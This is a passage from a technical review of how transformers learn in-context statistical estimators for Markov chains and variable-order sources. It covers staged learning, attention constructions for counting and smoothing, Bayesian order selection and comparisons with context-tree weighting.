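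In their main experiment, Varre and colleagues train this network on order-2 chains with five tokens, using prompts of 32 tokens. The transition probabilities for each context are drawn from a Dirichlet prior with α = 0.5. On the first plateau, both heads in the first layer attend evenly to all earlier tokens, so the network ignores the context. On the second plateau, both attend to the previous token, and the network behaves like a bigram estimator. Finally, one head shifts its attention to the token two places back, and the loss falls again. An ordinary attention-only transformer shows the same sequence. On order-3 chains, the plateaus in the test loss match the losses of the estimators that use fewer previous tokens.

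These prompts are far from the theorem's limit. With 25 contexts and 30 transitions, each context occurs little more than once on average, so raw trigram counts are nearly useless. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which estimator a transformer learns at finite lengths, even at the end of training, let alone on a plateau. The theorem describes the network well if it reaches such a point, but does not show whether the network will get there, how long it will stay or how it will leave. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature or the randomness of training eventually moves it away.

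It also does not determine the order of the phases. Under certain assumptions, an estimator that matches only the token two places back is also near-stationary, and when rows are drawn uniformly, that token matters as much as the previous one. Both heads nevertheless matched the previous token first.

### How sharp are the stages?

The order in which a transformer learns these statistics may depend partly on how much each position helps prediction. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a single fixed chain in which the next token depends on the last twelve tokens, divided into three groups of four. Influence decreases from the most recent group to the oldest. The network has a single attention layer with three heads, and it stores the chain in its weights instead of estimating it from the prompt.

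By step 60, all three heads attend mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one has moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attends to a different group. The network's predictions change in the same order. Yüksel and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the network to predictors that use one, two or all three groups. The first two divergences fall in turn and then rise again, while the third falls and stays low. The results are similar when the reference predictors are instead networks restricted to the last four or eight tokens.

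The number of stages depends on the task. When Yüksel and colleagues make the groups equally important, random differences at the start lead the network to learn one group first and then the other two together. When the groups differ slightly in importance, there are three partly overlapping stages. The network also completes fewer stages with smaller training sets. If the heads start out identical, they stay identical and learn only the first group.

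These results extend the account from random chains by showing that stages can appear with a single layer of attention. Stages therefore do not require two layers that depend on each other to learn, as in the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues. The results also suggest that long, clean plateaus require successive improvements to differ greatly in size. Sources with a richer structure than Markov chains produce stages too. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trains transformers on sentences from hierarchical grammars. In the first stage, the networks rely on the last few symbols. They use trigram statistics even where bigram statistics would be better, because they cannot yet identify from nearby symbols which grammatical rule produced the ending. Later stages correspond to learning the rules.

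Gibson and colleagues track predictions and attention throughout training on their finite sets of chains. With large sets, the predictions switch abruptly from unigram to bigram counting. The time of the switch depends on sequence length but, above a threshold, not on the number of chains. With small sets, the network memorises the chains and shifts gradually from identifying a chain by single tokens to identifying it by pairs. Attention to the previous token rises sharply in both cases, so a sudden change inside the network can accompany a gradual change in its predictions.

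The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. A sharp change appeared only in the sum of their contributions.

Softmax is another reason the choice of measure matters. Suppose a head's score for the previous token rises steadily from 0 to 8, while its scores for 99 other positions stay at 0. At scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the previous token gets 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% of the attention. Most of the increase comes in the middle of the period, so a plot of attention weights would show a transition even though the score rises at a constant rate.

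*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates which training samples contribute most to induction heads in language models. The usual score for induction behaviour jumps during a short window, but the influential samples are spread evenly over training. Inserting influential samples from earlier or later stages into the window helped the heads develop more than inserting random samples did. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window. The paper concludes that evidence accumulates steadily until the mechanism appears. These results make it unlikely that a special batch of data triggers the jump, but they do not establish that the weights change at a steady rate.

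## How attention can count and smooth

The two-layer circuit that copies preceding tokens and then matches them can compute the relative frequency of each continuation if it attends only to exact matches. But softmax gives every position some weight, and the weight on partial matches smooths the estimate.

### Counting in an eleven-token sequence

Take the sequence

A B C A B A C B B A B

and suppose that it comes from an order-2 chain, so the current context is A B. The first layer uses two heads. At every position, one head puts all its attention on the previous token (lag 1) and the other on the token two places back (lag 2). Each vector then contains its own token and the two before it.

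The second layer has one head, which compares the copied tokens with the current context. A position matches at lag 1 if the token just before it is B, and at lag 2 if the token two places before it is A. The table lists every position that has two tokens before it.

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Matching lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A B | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A | B C | none |
| 5 | B | C A | none |
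| 6 | A | A B | 1 and 2 |
| 7 | C | B A | none |
| 8 | B | A C | 2 |
| 9 | B | C B | 1 |
| 10 | A | B B | 1 |
| 11 | B | B A | none |

Positions 3 and 6 match at both lags. If their scores are far above the others, softmax gives each half the attention. The head returns the average of the tokens at those positions, C and A, so the prediction is 1/2 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 for C. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, since A B has occurred twice before, followed once by C and once by A. With only the lag-1 head in the first layer, the second layer would select positions 3, 6, 9 and 10 and return the bigram frequencies of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C.

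Attention collects these counts from the sequence for each prediction, whereas Mamba's construction keeps a running table for every context. The constructions below output the average directly, without a final softmax.

### Higher orders with fewer heads

This method uses one first-layer head for each lag, so an order-8 chain would need eight. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that it works at any order k with two attention-only layers. The paper also gives two constructions that need only one head per layer.

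One of these uses more layers. The first layer combines each token with its predecessor, so each vector describes two tokens. The second combines that vector with the one from two positions back, which makes four tokens, and each further layer doubles the number again. At order 7, three layers collect the eight tokens needed and a fourth does the matching. The depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the order. (The theorem gives ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers in total, which seems to leave out the matching layer, since at k = 1 the formula gives only one.)

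The other construction stores a whole context in one weighted average. Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, use weights proportional to powers of three. At order 2, the more recent token gets 1/4 of the weight and the older one 3/4. With the weights on A, B and C listed in that order, the context A B becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0), B A becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0), and A A becomes (1, 0, 0). Each context has a different average, so one head can copy the information that two heads copied before.

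Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which can give the wrong context the higher score. The code for A B has a dot product of 0.625 with itself but 0.75 with the code for A A. Layer normalisation, a standard transformer component, fixes this by rescaling each code to length 1, so the exact match scores 1 and A A scores 0.95.

The network also needs two versions of the code at each position. One describes the k tokens up to and including that position, for use as the current context. The other describes the k tokens before that position, for comparison with the current context. Rajaraman and colleagues compute the two codes in separate layers and match them in a third. Ekbote and colleagues save a layer by computing the code for the preceding tokens with attention, then using the MLP to remove its oldest token and add the current one.

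| Construction | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Uses MLP and layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | k | No |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Grows with log k | 1 | No |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Ekbote and colleagues | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Ekbote and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Yes |

All of these constructions approximate the maximum-likelihood estimator, and the approximation improves as the attention scores grow. In the last construction, the width depends on the vocabulary and not on the order k, but the number of bits each parameter needs grows with k and with the logarithm of the sequence length. At order 3, for example, the normalised codes for A A A and A A B have a dot product of 0.9965. To give an exact match 150 times the weight of this near miss, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 1,450.

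There are also limits on how small the network can be. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if a one-layer transformer computes the order-3 estimator on three tokens to within 1/(3T), then

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

where T is the sequence length, H the number of heads, d the width and p the number of bits of precision. The network's size must therefore grow almost in proportion to the sequence length. The bound is weak at ordinary lengths, however. With 32-bit numbers and 1,000 tokens, one head and a width of 9 already satisfy it, so it does not explain why the one-layer networks of Edelman and colleagues never learned to count pairs.

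Their other limits apply to attention-only networks in which every layer except the last attends by position alone. Such a network with two layers needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer to single out exact matches at order k in its second. A network with one head per layer needs more than 1 + log₂(k − 2) layers. These results do not rule out a network that makes the same predictions without singling out exact matches in its last layer.

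Trained networks with MLPs and layer normalisation needed fewer heads than these limits require of an attention-only network. Rajaraman and colleagues report low test loss up to order 4 with two layers of one head each, and up to order 8, the highest they tried, with three. They stress that their networks had to train for a long time. The single-headed networks of Edelman and colleagues, which failed at order 2, had no MLP or layer normalisation.

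### From construction to training

Ekbote and colleagues note that gradient descent may not find the construction in their theorem. Their training result covers only order-1 chains and a reduced model, in which gradient descent adjusts the first layer's positional scores and then the scale of the second layer's attention. The proof assumes that the MLP already computes what the construction requires. Under these assumptions, the loss approaches the optimum as the sequences get longer.

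As an example for higher orders, they trained a two-layer network with one head per layer on order-3 chains and plotted its attention. In the first layer, attention rose from lag 1 to lag 3 and then dropped to zero, as in the construction with powers of three. The second layer's attention was close to the pattern needed for counting.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about training. Its network has a first-layer head for each lag in a window of recent positions, a feed-forward layer that learns which lags to compare, and a second attention layer that averages the tokens at matching positions. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the three parts train one after another, and the network converges to a count-based estimator that uses a selected set of lags.

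The analysis makes two favourable assumptions: each head initially gives more weight to its own lag, and every transition probability in every chain exceeds a fixed positive bound. Dirichlet priors violate the second assumption because they can produce probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. In a simulation with order-2 chains, 100-token sequences and a window of three lags, training nevertheless went as predicted. The feed-forward layer came to select lags 1 and 2, the corresponding heads learned to copy the tokens at those lags, and the third head barely changed. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence when they train all the parts together.

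The network may select fewer lags than the chain uses. The feed-forward layer learns first, while attention is still nearly uniform, and the gradient at that stage favours sets of lags that are informative and match often. If all contexts are equally common, the gradient favours adding a lag only if this multiplies the information about the next token (measured by a version of χ² mutual information) by more than the vocabulary size. The selected set does not depend on the prompt length, so the network could use a lower-order estimator even for long prompts, where the full context would be better.

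Chen and colleagues follow the attention scale only until it reaches (log L)/8, for a prompt of L tokens. A matching position then has about L^(1/8) times the weight of a non-matching one. At 1,000 tokens that ratio is only 2.4, so attention is far from selecting only exact matches. The theorem guarantees counting in the limit of very long prompts, but at ordinary lengths the predictions also depend on how attention weights the non-matching positions.

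### Weighting partial matches

D'Angelo and colleagues give a formula for that case. They use a simplified, "disentangled" transformer, which has no MLP and, like the network of Varre and colleagues, keeps the output of each head separate. Their construction has a first-layer head for each lag, as in the eleven-token example, but the second layer can have scores of any size. Each lag r has a parameter βᵣ, and position s receives the weight

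wₛ = exp(sum of βᵣ over the lags r that match at s)

The prediction for token m is then

P(m | x) = (e^κ/|V| + Σₛ wₛ · 1[xₛ = m]) / (e^κ + Σₛ wₛ)

where 1[xₛ = m] is 1 if the token at s is m and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all positions with k predecessors. The terms with κ come from a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a fixed token placed before every sequence. Its vector has 1/|V| in every component, so attention to it pulls the prediction towards the uniform distribution. Its score κ is the same for every sequence. Without a BOS token, these terms disappear.

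If there is no BOS token and every lag has the same β, a position that matches at all but one lag has e^(−β) times the weight of an exact match. As β grows, this factor goes to zero and the formula approaches the maximum-likelihood estimator, provided the context has occurred before.

To obtain additive smoothing, set

κ = kβ + ln(α|V|)

Then e^κ = α|V| · e^(kβ). An exact match has weight e^(kβ), so dividing the numerator and denominator by this amount leaves 1 for each exact match and α|V| for the BOS token. Partial matches contribute at most e^(−β) each and vanish as β grows. The result is the add-α estimator:

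(N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + α|V|)

In the eleven-token example with α = 1, the BOS token gets 3/5 of the attention and the two exact matches get 1/5 each. The prediction is 2/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 2/5 for C, as Laplace's rule requires. The BOS token's share falls as exact matches accumulate, although its score stays the same. That score has to be set in proportion to the others, because if training increased β but left κ unchanged, the BOS token would lose its influence and the network would return to predicting from raw counts.

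### A mixture over orders

With a moderate β and no BOS token, the smoothing comes from partial matches instead. Suppose e^β = 4 for both lags. Exact matches then have weight 16, positions that match at one lag have weight 4, and the rest have weight 1. The weights in the eleven-token sequence sum to 48, with 21 on A, 10 on B and 17 on C, so the predicted probabilities are 0.44, 0.21 and 0.35. B has never followed A B, but it now gets a substantial probability because it appears at several partial matches.

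D'Angelo and colleagues show that this weighted average is also a mixture of estimators of different orders. Let γ = e^β − 1. A position that matches at j lags has weight e^(jβ) = (1 + γ)^j. For an exact match at order 2, this expands to

(1 + γ)² = 1 + 2γ + γ²

The position therefore counts once as an ordinary token, twice as a one-lag match with factor γ, and once as a two-lag match with factor γ². Doing this for every position and collecting the terms gives the following, with γ = 3:

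| Lags required to match | Count for A | Count for B | Count for C | Factor | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9/48 ≈ 0.19 |
| One (lag 1 or lag 2) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 21/48 ≈ 0.44 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18/48 ≈ 0.38 |

In general, if Kᵢ is the total count for sets of i lags, order i has the weight

λᵢ = γⁱKᵢ / Σⱼ γʲKⱼ

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing also mixes estimates of all orders. The version that D'Angelo and colleagues compare with the transformer uses the same weights for every sequence, whereas the weights here depend on the number of matches in the prompt. If A B had never occurred before, the last row of the table would be zero and the prediction would come only from the lower orders. Practical Jelinek–Mercer models also use count-dependent weights, but engineers fit them on held-out text. In the transformer, one parameter determines how the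 weights depend on all possible counts.

The other difference is which tokens count as lower-order matches. After the context A B, the order-1 estimate in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses only the tokens that have followed B. The transformer also includes the tokens that came two places after an A, whatever was in between. In the example, this changes the order-1 frequencies from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

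At very large β, attention concentrates on the positions with the most matching lags. This limit corresponds only loosely to the selection rule of Katz back-off, though D'Angelo and colleagues describe it as that rule. Attention does not discount the observed counts as Katz does, so in the example B's probability goes to zero as β grows. If no position matches both lags and the lags have the same β, attention averages over the positions that match either one, whereas Katz uses only those that match the most recent token.

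The mixture weights depend on how often contexts have matched, not on how well each order has predicted. Context-tree weighting uses predictive success, so it can favour a lower order even when long contexts have matched often.

### Pseudo-counts and prompt length

Partial matches can also imitate additive smoothing. If we divide every term in the example by γ², each exact match counts as 1 and the lower-order terms become extra counts of 1.33 for A, 1.11 for B and 0.89 for C. Laplace's rule would add 1 to each. If the rows of the transition matrix are independent, the differences between these extra counts are only noise, but a network without a BOS token may have no better source of smoothing.

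The extra counts increase with the length of the prompt, because more positions match at one lag or none. A Dirichlet prior calls for the same α at every length, so β has to rise to compensate. D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation

β ≈ ln(1 + |V| / ((1 + α|V|^(k+1)/(T − k − 1))^(1/k) − 1))

for a prompt of T tokens. It assumes that all contexts are equally common and that the extra counts stay close to their averages. With five tokens, order 2 and α = 1, it gives β ≈ 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,024.

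Testing networks on longer prompts than they saw in training could distinguish the two kinds of smoothing. If β is fixed at the value for 64 tokens, exact and partial matches increase at the same rate as the prompt gets longer, so the extra counts keep about two thirds of the influence on the prediction however long the prompt is. The influence of a BOS pseudo-count instead shrinks towards zero. Two networks that make almost the same predictions at 64 tokens could therefore differ greatly at 1,024.

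### Independent rows, with and without a BOS token

D'Angelo and colleagues compare three kinds of network on their last-token prediction task, with five tokens and order 2. The first is the construction, with its weights set by hand and only β left to train or calculate from the formula. The second is a disentangled transformer of the same shape with all its weights trained. The third is a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP, layer normalisation and 64-dimensional vectors. Training lasts for a million steps of 32 sequences each. They plot curves of the KL divergence from the true transition row to the prediction.

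When the rows of the transition matrix are drawn independently from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, Laplace's rule is optimal. Without a BOS token, the construction with β = 100 behaves like the maximum-likelihood estimator and does badly on short prompts. A token that has followed only partial matches of the current context gets a probability of around e^(−100), so the loss is very large when that token occurs. When β is set by the formula instead, the divergence is close to that of Laplace's rule. Trained networks achieve similar results.

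With a BOS token, the construction comes close to the optimum even at β = 100, as the derivation predicts, and trained networks do too. At 64 tokens, contexts are so rare that Laplace's rule puts about two thirds of the weight on the uniform distribution, and a network that used raw counts would do far worse.

The two kinds of smoothing both come close to the optimum, so the curves are less useful for telling them apart. D'Angelo and colleagues look at the weights and attention to identify the mechanism.

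### Rows that resemble each other

Partial matches are more useful when contexts that share a token have similar rows. D'Angelo and colleagues create such chains with a hierarchical Dirichlet prior. They first draw a base distribution over the tokens, then a row for each single-token context, centred on the base. Finally, they draw a row for each two-token context, centred on the row of its more recent token. For the context A B this last step is

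π(· | A B) ~ Dirichlet(η₂ · π(· | B))

The parameter η₂ controls how close the rows stay to their centre, and a similar parameter η₁ does the same one level up. Both are 5 in the experiments. If the row for B were known, the best prediction after A B would be

(N(A B, m) + 5 · π(m | B)) / (N(A B) + 5)

This is MacKay and Peto's formula with five imaginary observations. In practice, the predictor also has to estimate the row for B, and the exact posterior mean has no simple formula.

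D'Angelo and colleagues train networks at nine prompt lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens, with three random seeds. All three kinds of network have nearly the same divergence from the true row, and all do much better than add-α smoothing with any of the constants tried. The construction has only two trainable numbers here, β₁ for the more recent token and β₂ for the older one, yet it does as well as the fully trained networks. This is good evidence that weighting partial matches is enough to explain the trained networks' performance.

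The comparison does not show how close the networks come to the optimum. Add-α smoothing ignores the relations between rows, so it is a weak baseline for these chains. A fitted Jelinek–Mercer mixture or MacKay and Peto's estimator would be a stronger baseline, and one could approximate the Bayes-optimal prediction by sampling from the posterior. The networks' agreement could also mean that they all fall short of the optimum by about the same amount.

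### Inside the trained networks

The trained weights and attention patterns resemble the construction. In the hierarchical task, one first-layer head copies the previous token and the other copies the token two places back. The second layer attends most to positions that match at both lags but also gives some weight to partial matches. The standard transformer shows the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the simplified architecture.

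When the rows of the transition matrix are independent, attention patterns help distinguish mechanisms that the loss curves cannot. The trained network spreads its attention over exact and partial matches when there is no BOS token, but attends to exact matches and the BOS token when there is one, as additive smoothing requires. In the hierarchical task, the network still uses partial matches even with a BOS token. The same architecture therefore smooths differently depending on whether partial matches are informative.

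Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The network without a BOS token started with the copying heads in its first layer already in place, so training only had to find the second layer. The attention plots for independent rows come from a single 64-token sequence and a training run that converged. The evidence comes from weights and attention patterns, not interventions, so it does not rule out other sources of smoothing, such as the MLP in the standard transformer.

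Each block of the second layer's weight matrix compares one token of the current context with one copied token, and the result depends only on whether the two are equal. D'Angelo and colleagues partly explain this by symmetry. Relabelling the tokens does not change the distribution of training sequences, and if the initial weights share this symmetry, gradient flow preserves it, so comparisons between tokens must depend only on equality. Symmetry does not determine which tokens the network compares or how strongly it weights each match, so the network's agreement with the construction on those points is more informative than its use of equality tests.

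In the hierarchical task, the trained networks give more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the older token, so β₁ is larger than β₂. This fits the way the chains are made, since the rows for A B and C B have the same centre but those for A B and A C generally do not. In the eleven-token example, replacing the equal factors of 4 with 8 for lag 1 and 2 for lag 2 changes the prediction from 0.44, 0.21 and 0.35 to 0.46, 0.22 and 0.31. An exact match still has weight 16, but the estimate moves closer to the bigram frequencies.

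With equally soft attention, the single-head code of Ekbote and colleagues would instead favour contexts that share the older token. In the normalised codes for order 2, the older token has three times the weight of the newer one, so A B scores 0.9 against A C but only 0.1 against C B. The two constructions make the same predictions when attention selects only exact matches, but they smooth differently when it also includes partial matches. Predictions for rare contexts could therefore help identify which circuit a network uses.

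D'Angelo and colleagues note that their account of why β₁ is larger does not prove that the learned values are optimal. The best parameters for their estimator remain unknown under both priors, and the formula for β with independent rows is only an approximation. Their theory covers disentangled networks with two layers, and all their experiments use five tokens and order 2. Because every training chain has the same order, one setting of β can suit all sequences of a given length.

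## Choosing the order when it varies

When the order of the chain differs from one sequence to the next, the network has to infer from each prompt both how many past tokens matter and what the transition probabilities are.

### Two possible orders

Suppose that each sequence comes from an order-1 or an order-2 chain with equal probability, and that every row is an independent draw from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. Write uₛ for the last s tokens. The Bayes-optimal prediction is a weighted average of the add-α estimates for the two orders:

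P(m | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · (N(uₛ, m) + α) / (N(uₛ) + α|V|)

The weight P(s | x) is the posterior probability of order s. It is proportional to the prior probability of that order times P(x | s), the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the prompt averaged over all chains of order s. If we take the opening tokens as given and set α = 1, the marginal likelihood is a product over the contexts of length s:

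P(x | s) = ∏ᵤ (|V| − 1)! · ∏ₘ N(u, m)! / (N(u) + |V| − 1)!

Multiplying the probabilities that Laplace's rule gives to each token in the prompt, based on the tokens before it, produces the same number. An order therefore gains weight when it has predicted the prompt well so far.

Take the sequence A A B B A A B B A A on two tokens, with the first two tokens as given.

| Order | What followed each context | Marginal likelihood | Posterior weight | Probability that B is next |
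|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B twice each, after both A and B | 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900 | 0.08 | 1/2 |
| 2 | The same token twice, after each of four contexts | (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 | 0.92 | 3/4 |

The optimal prediction gives B a probability of 0.73, already close to the order-2 estimate after ten tokens.

An order-2 chain can reproduce any order-1 chain, so it always fits the prompt at least as well. It can still have the lower marginal likelihood, because it has more rows of transition probabilities to estimate from the same data. Suppose B has come next after all eight occurrences of A, a pattern both orders can fit perfectly. Under order 1, Laplace's rule gives these eight outcomes a probability of 1/9. If four of the eight As came after an A and four after a B, order 2 estimates the probability of B separately in each context. Each set of four outcomes then has probability 1/5, and the product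 is 1/25.

### How large the penalty is

Deora and colleagues use a standard approximation for long prompts of T tokens:

log P(x | s) ≈ log (highest probability of the prompt under any order-s chain) − |V|ˢ(|V| − 1)/2 · log T

The first term measures fit, and the second is a penalty of ½ log T for each free probability. On a prompt from an order-1 chain, the difference in fit between the orders becomes small relative to the penalty, so order 1 is chosen. On a prompt from a higher-order chain, the higher order's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T, so the higher order is eventually chosen.

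With three tokens and T = 300, the length in the main experiment, the penalty is 154 nats for order 3 and 17 for order 1, a difference of 137. The approximation is rough at this length because it uses log T for every row, as if the whole prompt had gone into estimating each one. Each of the 27 contexts of length three occurs only about 11 times. Replacing log T with the logarithm of the number of visits to each context reduces the difference to 51 nats. The exact formula gives an average difference of 54 nats if the rows are uniform draws and all contexts are equally common.

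The correction can change which order is selected. In a random order-3 chain with equally common contexts, knowing the two older tokens lowers the loss by about 0.24 nats per token, or 70 nats over the prompt. Order 3 gains roughly another 26 nats by fitting chance fluctuations. A penalty of 137 nats would outweigh this 96-nat total and wrongly select order 1, whereas the exact marginal likelihood favours order 3 by about 40 nats. On a prompt from an order-1 chain, only the 26 nats from chance remain, and the exact marginal likelihood favours order 1 by about 29 nats. A Bayes-optimal predictor would therefore nearly always put almost all its probability on the correct order well before the end of the prompt.

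### Transformers trained on two orders

Deora and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random chains of orders 1 and 3, in equal proportions, and a two-layer transformer on chains of orders 1 and 2, using 200-token prompts for the second. All the chains used a vocabulary of three tokens. They measured the KL divergence between each network's prediction after the last token and the frequencies counted for each context length.

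Both networks learned to adapt to the prompt. On new order-1 chains, their predictions were closest to bigram frequencies, and on new chains of the higher order, they were closest to trigram or tetragram (four-token) frequencies. At these prompt lengths, a match with raw frequencies does not show which smoothing rule the network uses or whether it averages over orders. The posterior puts nearly all its weight on one order by the end of the prompt, so averaging gives almost the same predictions as picking the order that has predicted better so far. Short prompts that leave both orders plausible would distinguish the two procedures, because the optimal prediction then lies between the two estimates, at a point that the marginal likelihoods determine.

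Deora and colleagues also tested prompts of different lengths. For order-1 chains, the divergence from bigram frequencies stayed low at every length, while the divergence from tetragram frequencies was large on short prompts and fell as they grew. The large divergence on short prompts is good evidence that the network does not rely on tetragram counts there. It is weaker evidence of how much weight order 3 receives, because raw tetragram frequencies are so noisy when a context has appeared only a few times that any sensible predictor would be far from them.

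A six-layer transformer with 30-dimensional vectors learned bigram predictions on order-1 chains but never learned tetragram predictions on order-3 chains. Every wider version learned both, and wider networks learned them sooner. LSTMs, an older, recurrent kind of network, needed much more capacity than transformers to switch reliably between the two kinds of prediction.

### Is it a preference for simplicity?

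Deora and colleagues call this behaviour an in-context Occam's razor, after the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. The behaviour depends on the training data. In their control experiment, networks trained only on order-3 chains, or only on order-2 chains, kept using the longer context when the prompt came from an order-1 chain, rather than switching to bigram frequencies.

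Bayesian inference predicts this failure. If all training chains have order 3 and independent rows, the optimal predictor uses order-3 counts on every prompt, because the prior gives zero probability to chains whose rows are exactly equal whenever the last token is the same. Adding order-1 chains to the training mixture gives the simpler hypothesis a prior probability, and the marginal likelihood then favors it on order-1 prompts. For the final predictions, then, "Occam's razor" means little more than inference under the training mixture. The size of the preference also depends on the prior within each order. If the rows of the order-3 chains resembled each other, splitting the evidence among them would reduce the marginal likelihood less, and the preference for order 1 would be weaker.

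There is better evidence for a separate preference during training. When Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90%, the network learned bigram predictions for order-1 chains even at the lowest shares. As the share rose, tetragram predictions became harder to learn, and the network tended to use bigram-like predictions on both kinds of chain. The posterior cannot explain this, because a 90% share of order-1 sequences adds only log 9, or 2.2 nats, to the log odds in favour of order 1, while a typical order-3 prompt favours order 3 by about 40 nats. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences at each step, partly removed the difficulty, so the problem is in how training finds the higher-order solution. This fits the plateaus near lower-order estimators described earlier.

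Deora and colleagues also tested a network on orders missing from its training mixture. The network was trained on 400-token sequences from chains of orders 1 and 3, then given prompts from chains of orders 2 and 4. On order 4 it used tetragram frequencies, the longest statistics it had learned. On order 2 its predictions were about equally close to trigram and tetragram frequencies, and clearly farther from bigram frequencies. At 300 tokens, the second-closest statistic was 2.6 times as far from the network's predictions as the closest on order-1 prompts and 2.1 times as far on order-3 prompts, but only 1.1 times as far on order-2 prompts.

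The apparent indecision in the order-2 result comes partly from the measure. An exact Bayesian predictor for this training mixture would favour order 3 over order 1 by roughly 25 nats on such a prompt, so it would use order-3 counts almost exclusively. But with 11 visits per context, Laplace's rule moves its predictions away from the raw tetragram frequencies, and on average they would be only about a third further from the trigram frequencies than from the tetragram ones. The network's gap is even smaller, which suggests some influence from trigram statistics. Attention that gives partial weight to partly matching contexts would have this effect, though nobody has tested that explanation here.

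Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on examples that fitted both of two rules, copying the first bit of the input and taking the majority of three other bits. On new inputs where the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 tended to follow the copying rule. The mixture of tasks in its training data is not public, so this experiment cannot distinguish a general preference for simplicity from inference about which rules are common.

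### Context trees

The useful length of context can also vary within a single sequence. In a variable-order Markov chain, some recent tokens settle the next-token distribution on their own, while others require a look further back. A context tree records which contexts matter. This one has three tokens and a maximum depth of two:

```
Last token
├── B: use the row for B
├── C: use the row for C
└── A: check the token before it
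    ├── A: use the row for A A
    ├── B: use the row for B A
    └── C: use the row for C A
```

After B, the next token is drawn from the same row whatever came before. After A, it is drawn from one of three rows, depending on the token before A, so a sequence ending in C A uses the row for C A. Each end point of the tree is a leaf, and every history leads to exactly one leaf. A fixed-order chain is the special case in which all leaves have the same depth.

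This chain is also an order-2 chain, so an order-2 estimator would eventually learn it. But that estimator keeps nine rows where the chain has five, so it splits the evidence about what follows B among the contexts A B, B B and C B, and does the same for C. An order-1 estimator pools the evidence for B and C correctly, but it also mixes the three rows that apply after A, and more data doesn't correct that error.

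Inference requires a prior over trees as well as over rows. The usual prior grows the tree from the root, where the context is empty. Each node above the maximum depth D becomes a leaf with probability λ. Otherwise it branches into one child for each token in the vocabulary. Every leaf then receives an independent row drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

### Averaging over every tree

There are five possible trees with two tokens and a maximum depth of two, but about 6 × 10²⁵ with three tokens and a maximum depth of five. Context-tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced for data compression in 1995, averages over all the possible trees without listing them.

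CTW computes two numbers for each context u. The first, Pₑ(u), is the marginal likelihood of the tokens that followed u if they all came from one row. The second, P_w(u), allows for the possibility that the tree branches at u. At the maximum depth, P_w(u) = Pₑ(u). At every other node,

P_w(u) = λ · Pₑ(u) + (1 − λ) · ∏_q P_w(qu)

where qu is the context u with the token q added at its older end. The algorithm starts with the longest contexts and works up to the root. The value at the root is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over every tree and every set of rows with the right prior weights. For three tokens and D = 5, this takes at most 364 nodes.

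The earlier sequence, A A B B A A B B A A, shows the calculation. Let D = 2, λ = 1/2 and α = 1, with the first two tokens again taken as given.

| Context | What followed | Pₑ | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | B twice | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B A | A twice | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A B | B twice | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B B | A twice | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A | A twice, B twice | 1/30 | 13/180 |
| B | A twice, B twice | 1/30 | 13/180 |
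| Empty | A four times, B four times | 1/630 | 0.0034 |

For context A, the recursion gives ½ × 1/30 + ½ × 1/3 × 1/3 = 13/180. Most of this comes from the second term, so the evidence favours branching. Adding up the data's probability under each of the five possible trees by hand, weighted by the tree's prior probability, also gives 0.0034 at the root.

These numbers determine how much weight each context length receives in the next prediction. The sequence ends in A A. The empty context gets a weight of 0.23, A gets 0.18 and A A gets 0.59. The first two give B a probability of 1/2 and the third gives it 3/4, so CTW gives B a probability of 0.65. This is closer to 1/2 than the prediction from the earlier mixture of two orders, because CTW also includes trees that use no past tokens or branch after only one of the tokens.

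### How close transformers come to CTW

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024) directly compare transformers with CTW in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*. Their main experiment uses three tokens, trees of depth up to five and prompts of 1,536 tokens. The prior has λ = 0.15 and α = 1/2. They train the transformers on sequences from 20,000 random trees and test them on 8,192 new ones. The transformers have eight attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors.

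A one-layer transformer predicted only slightly better than single-token frequencies. With two or more layers, the transformer stayed fairly close to CTW along the whole prompt. More layers gave small improvements, which levelled off at four.

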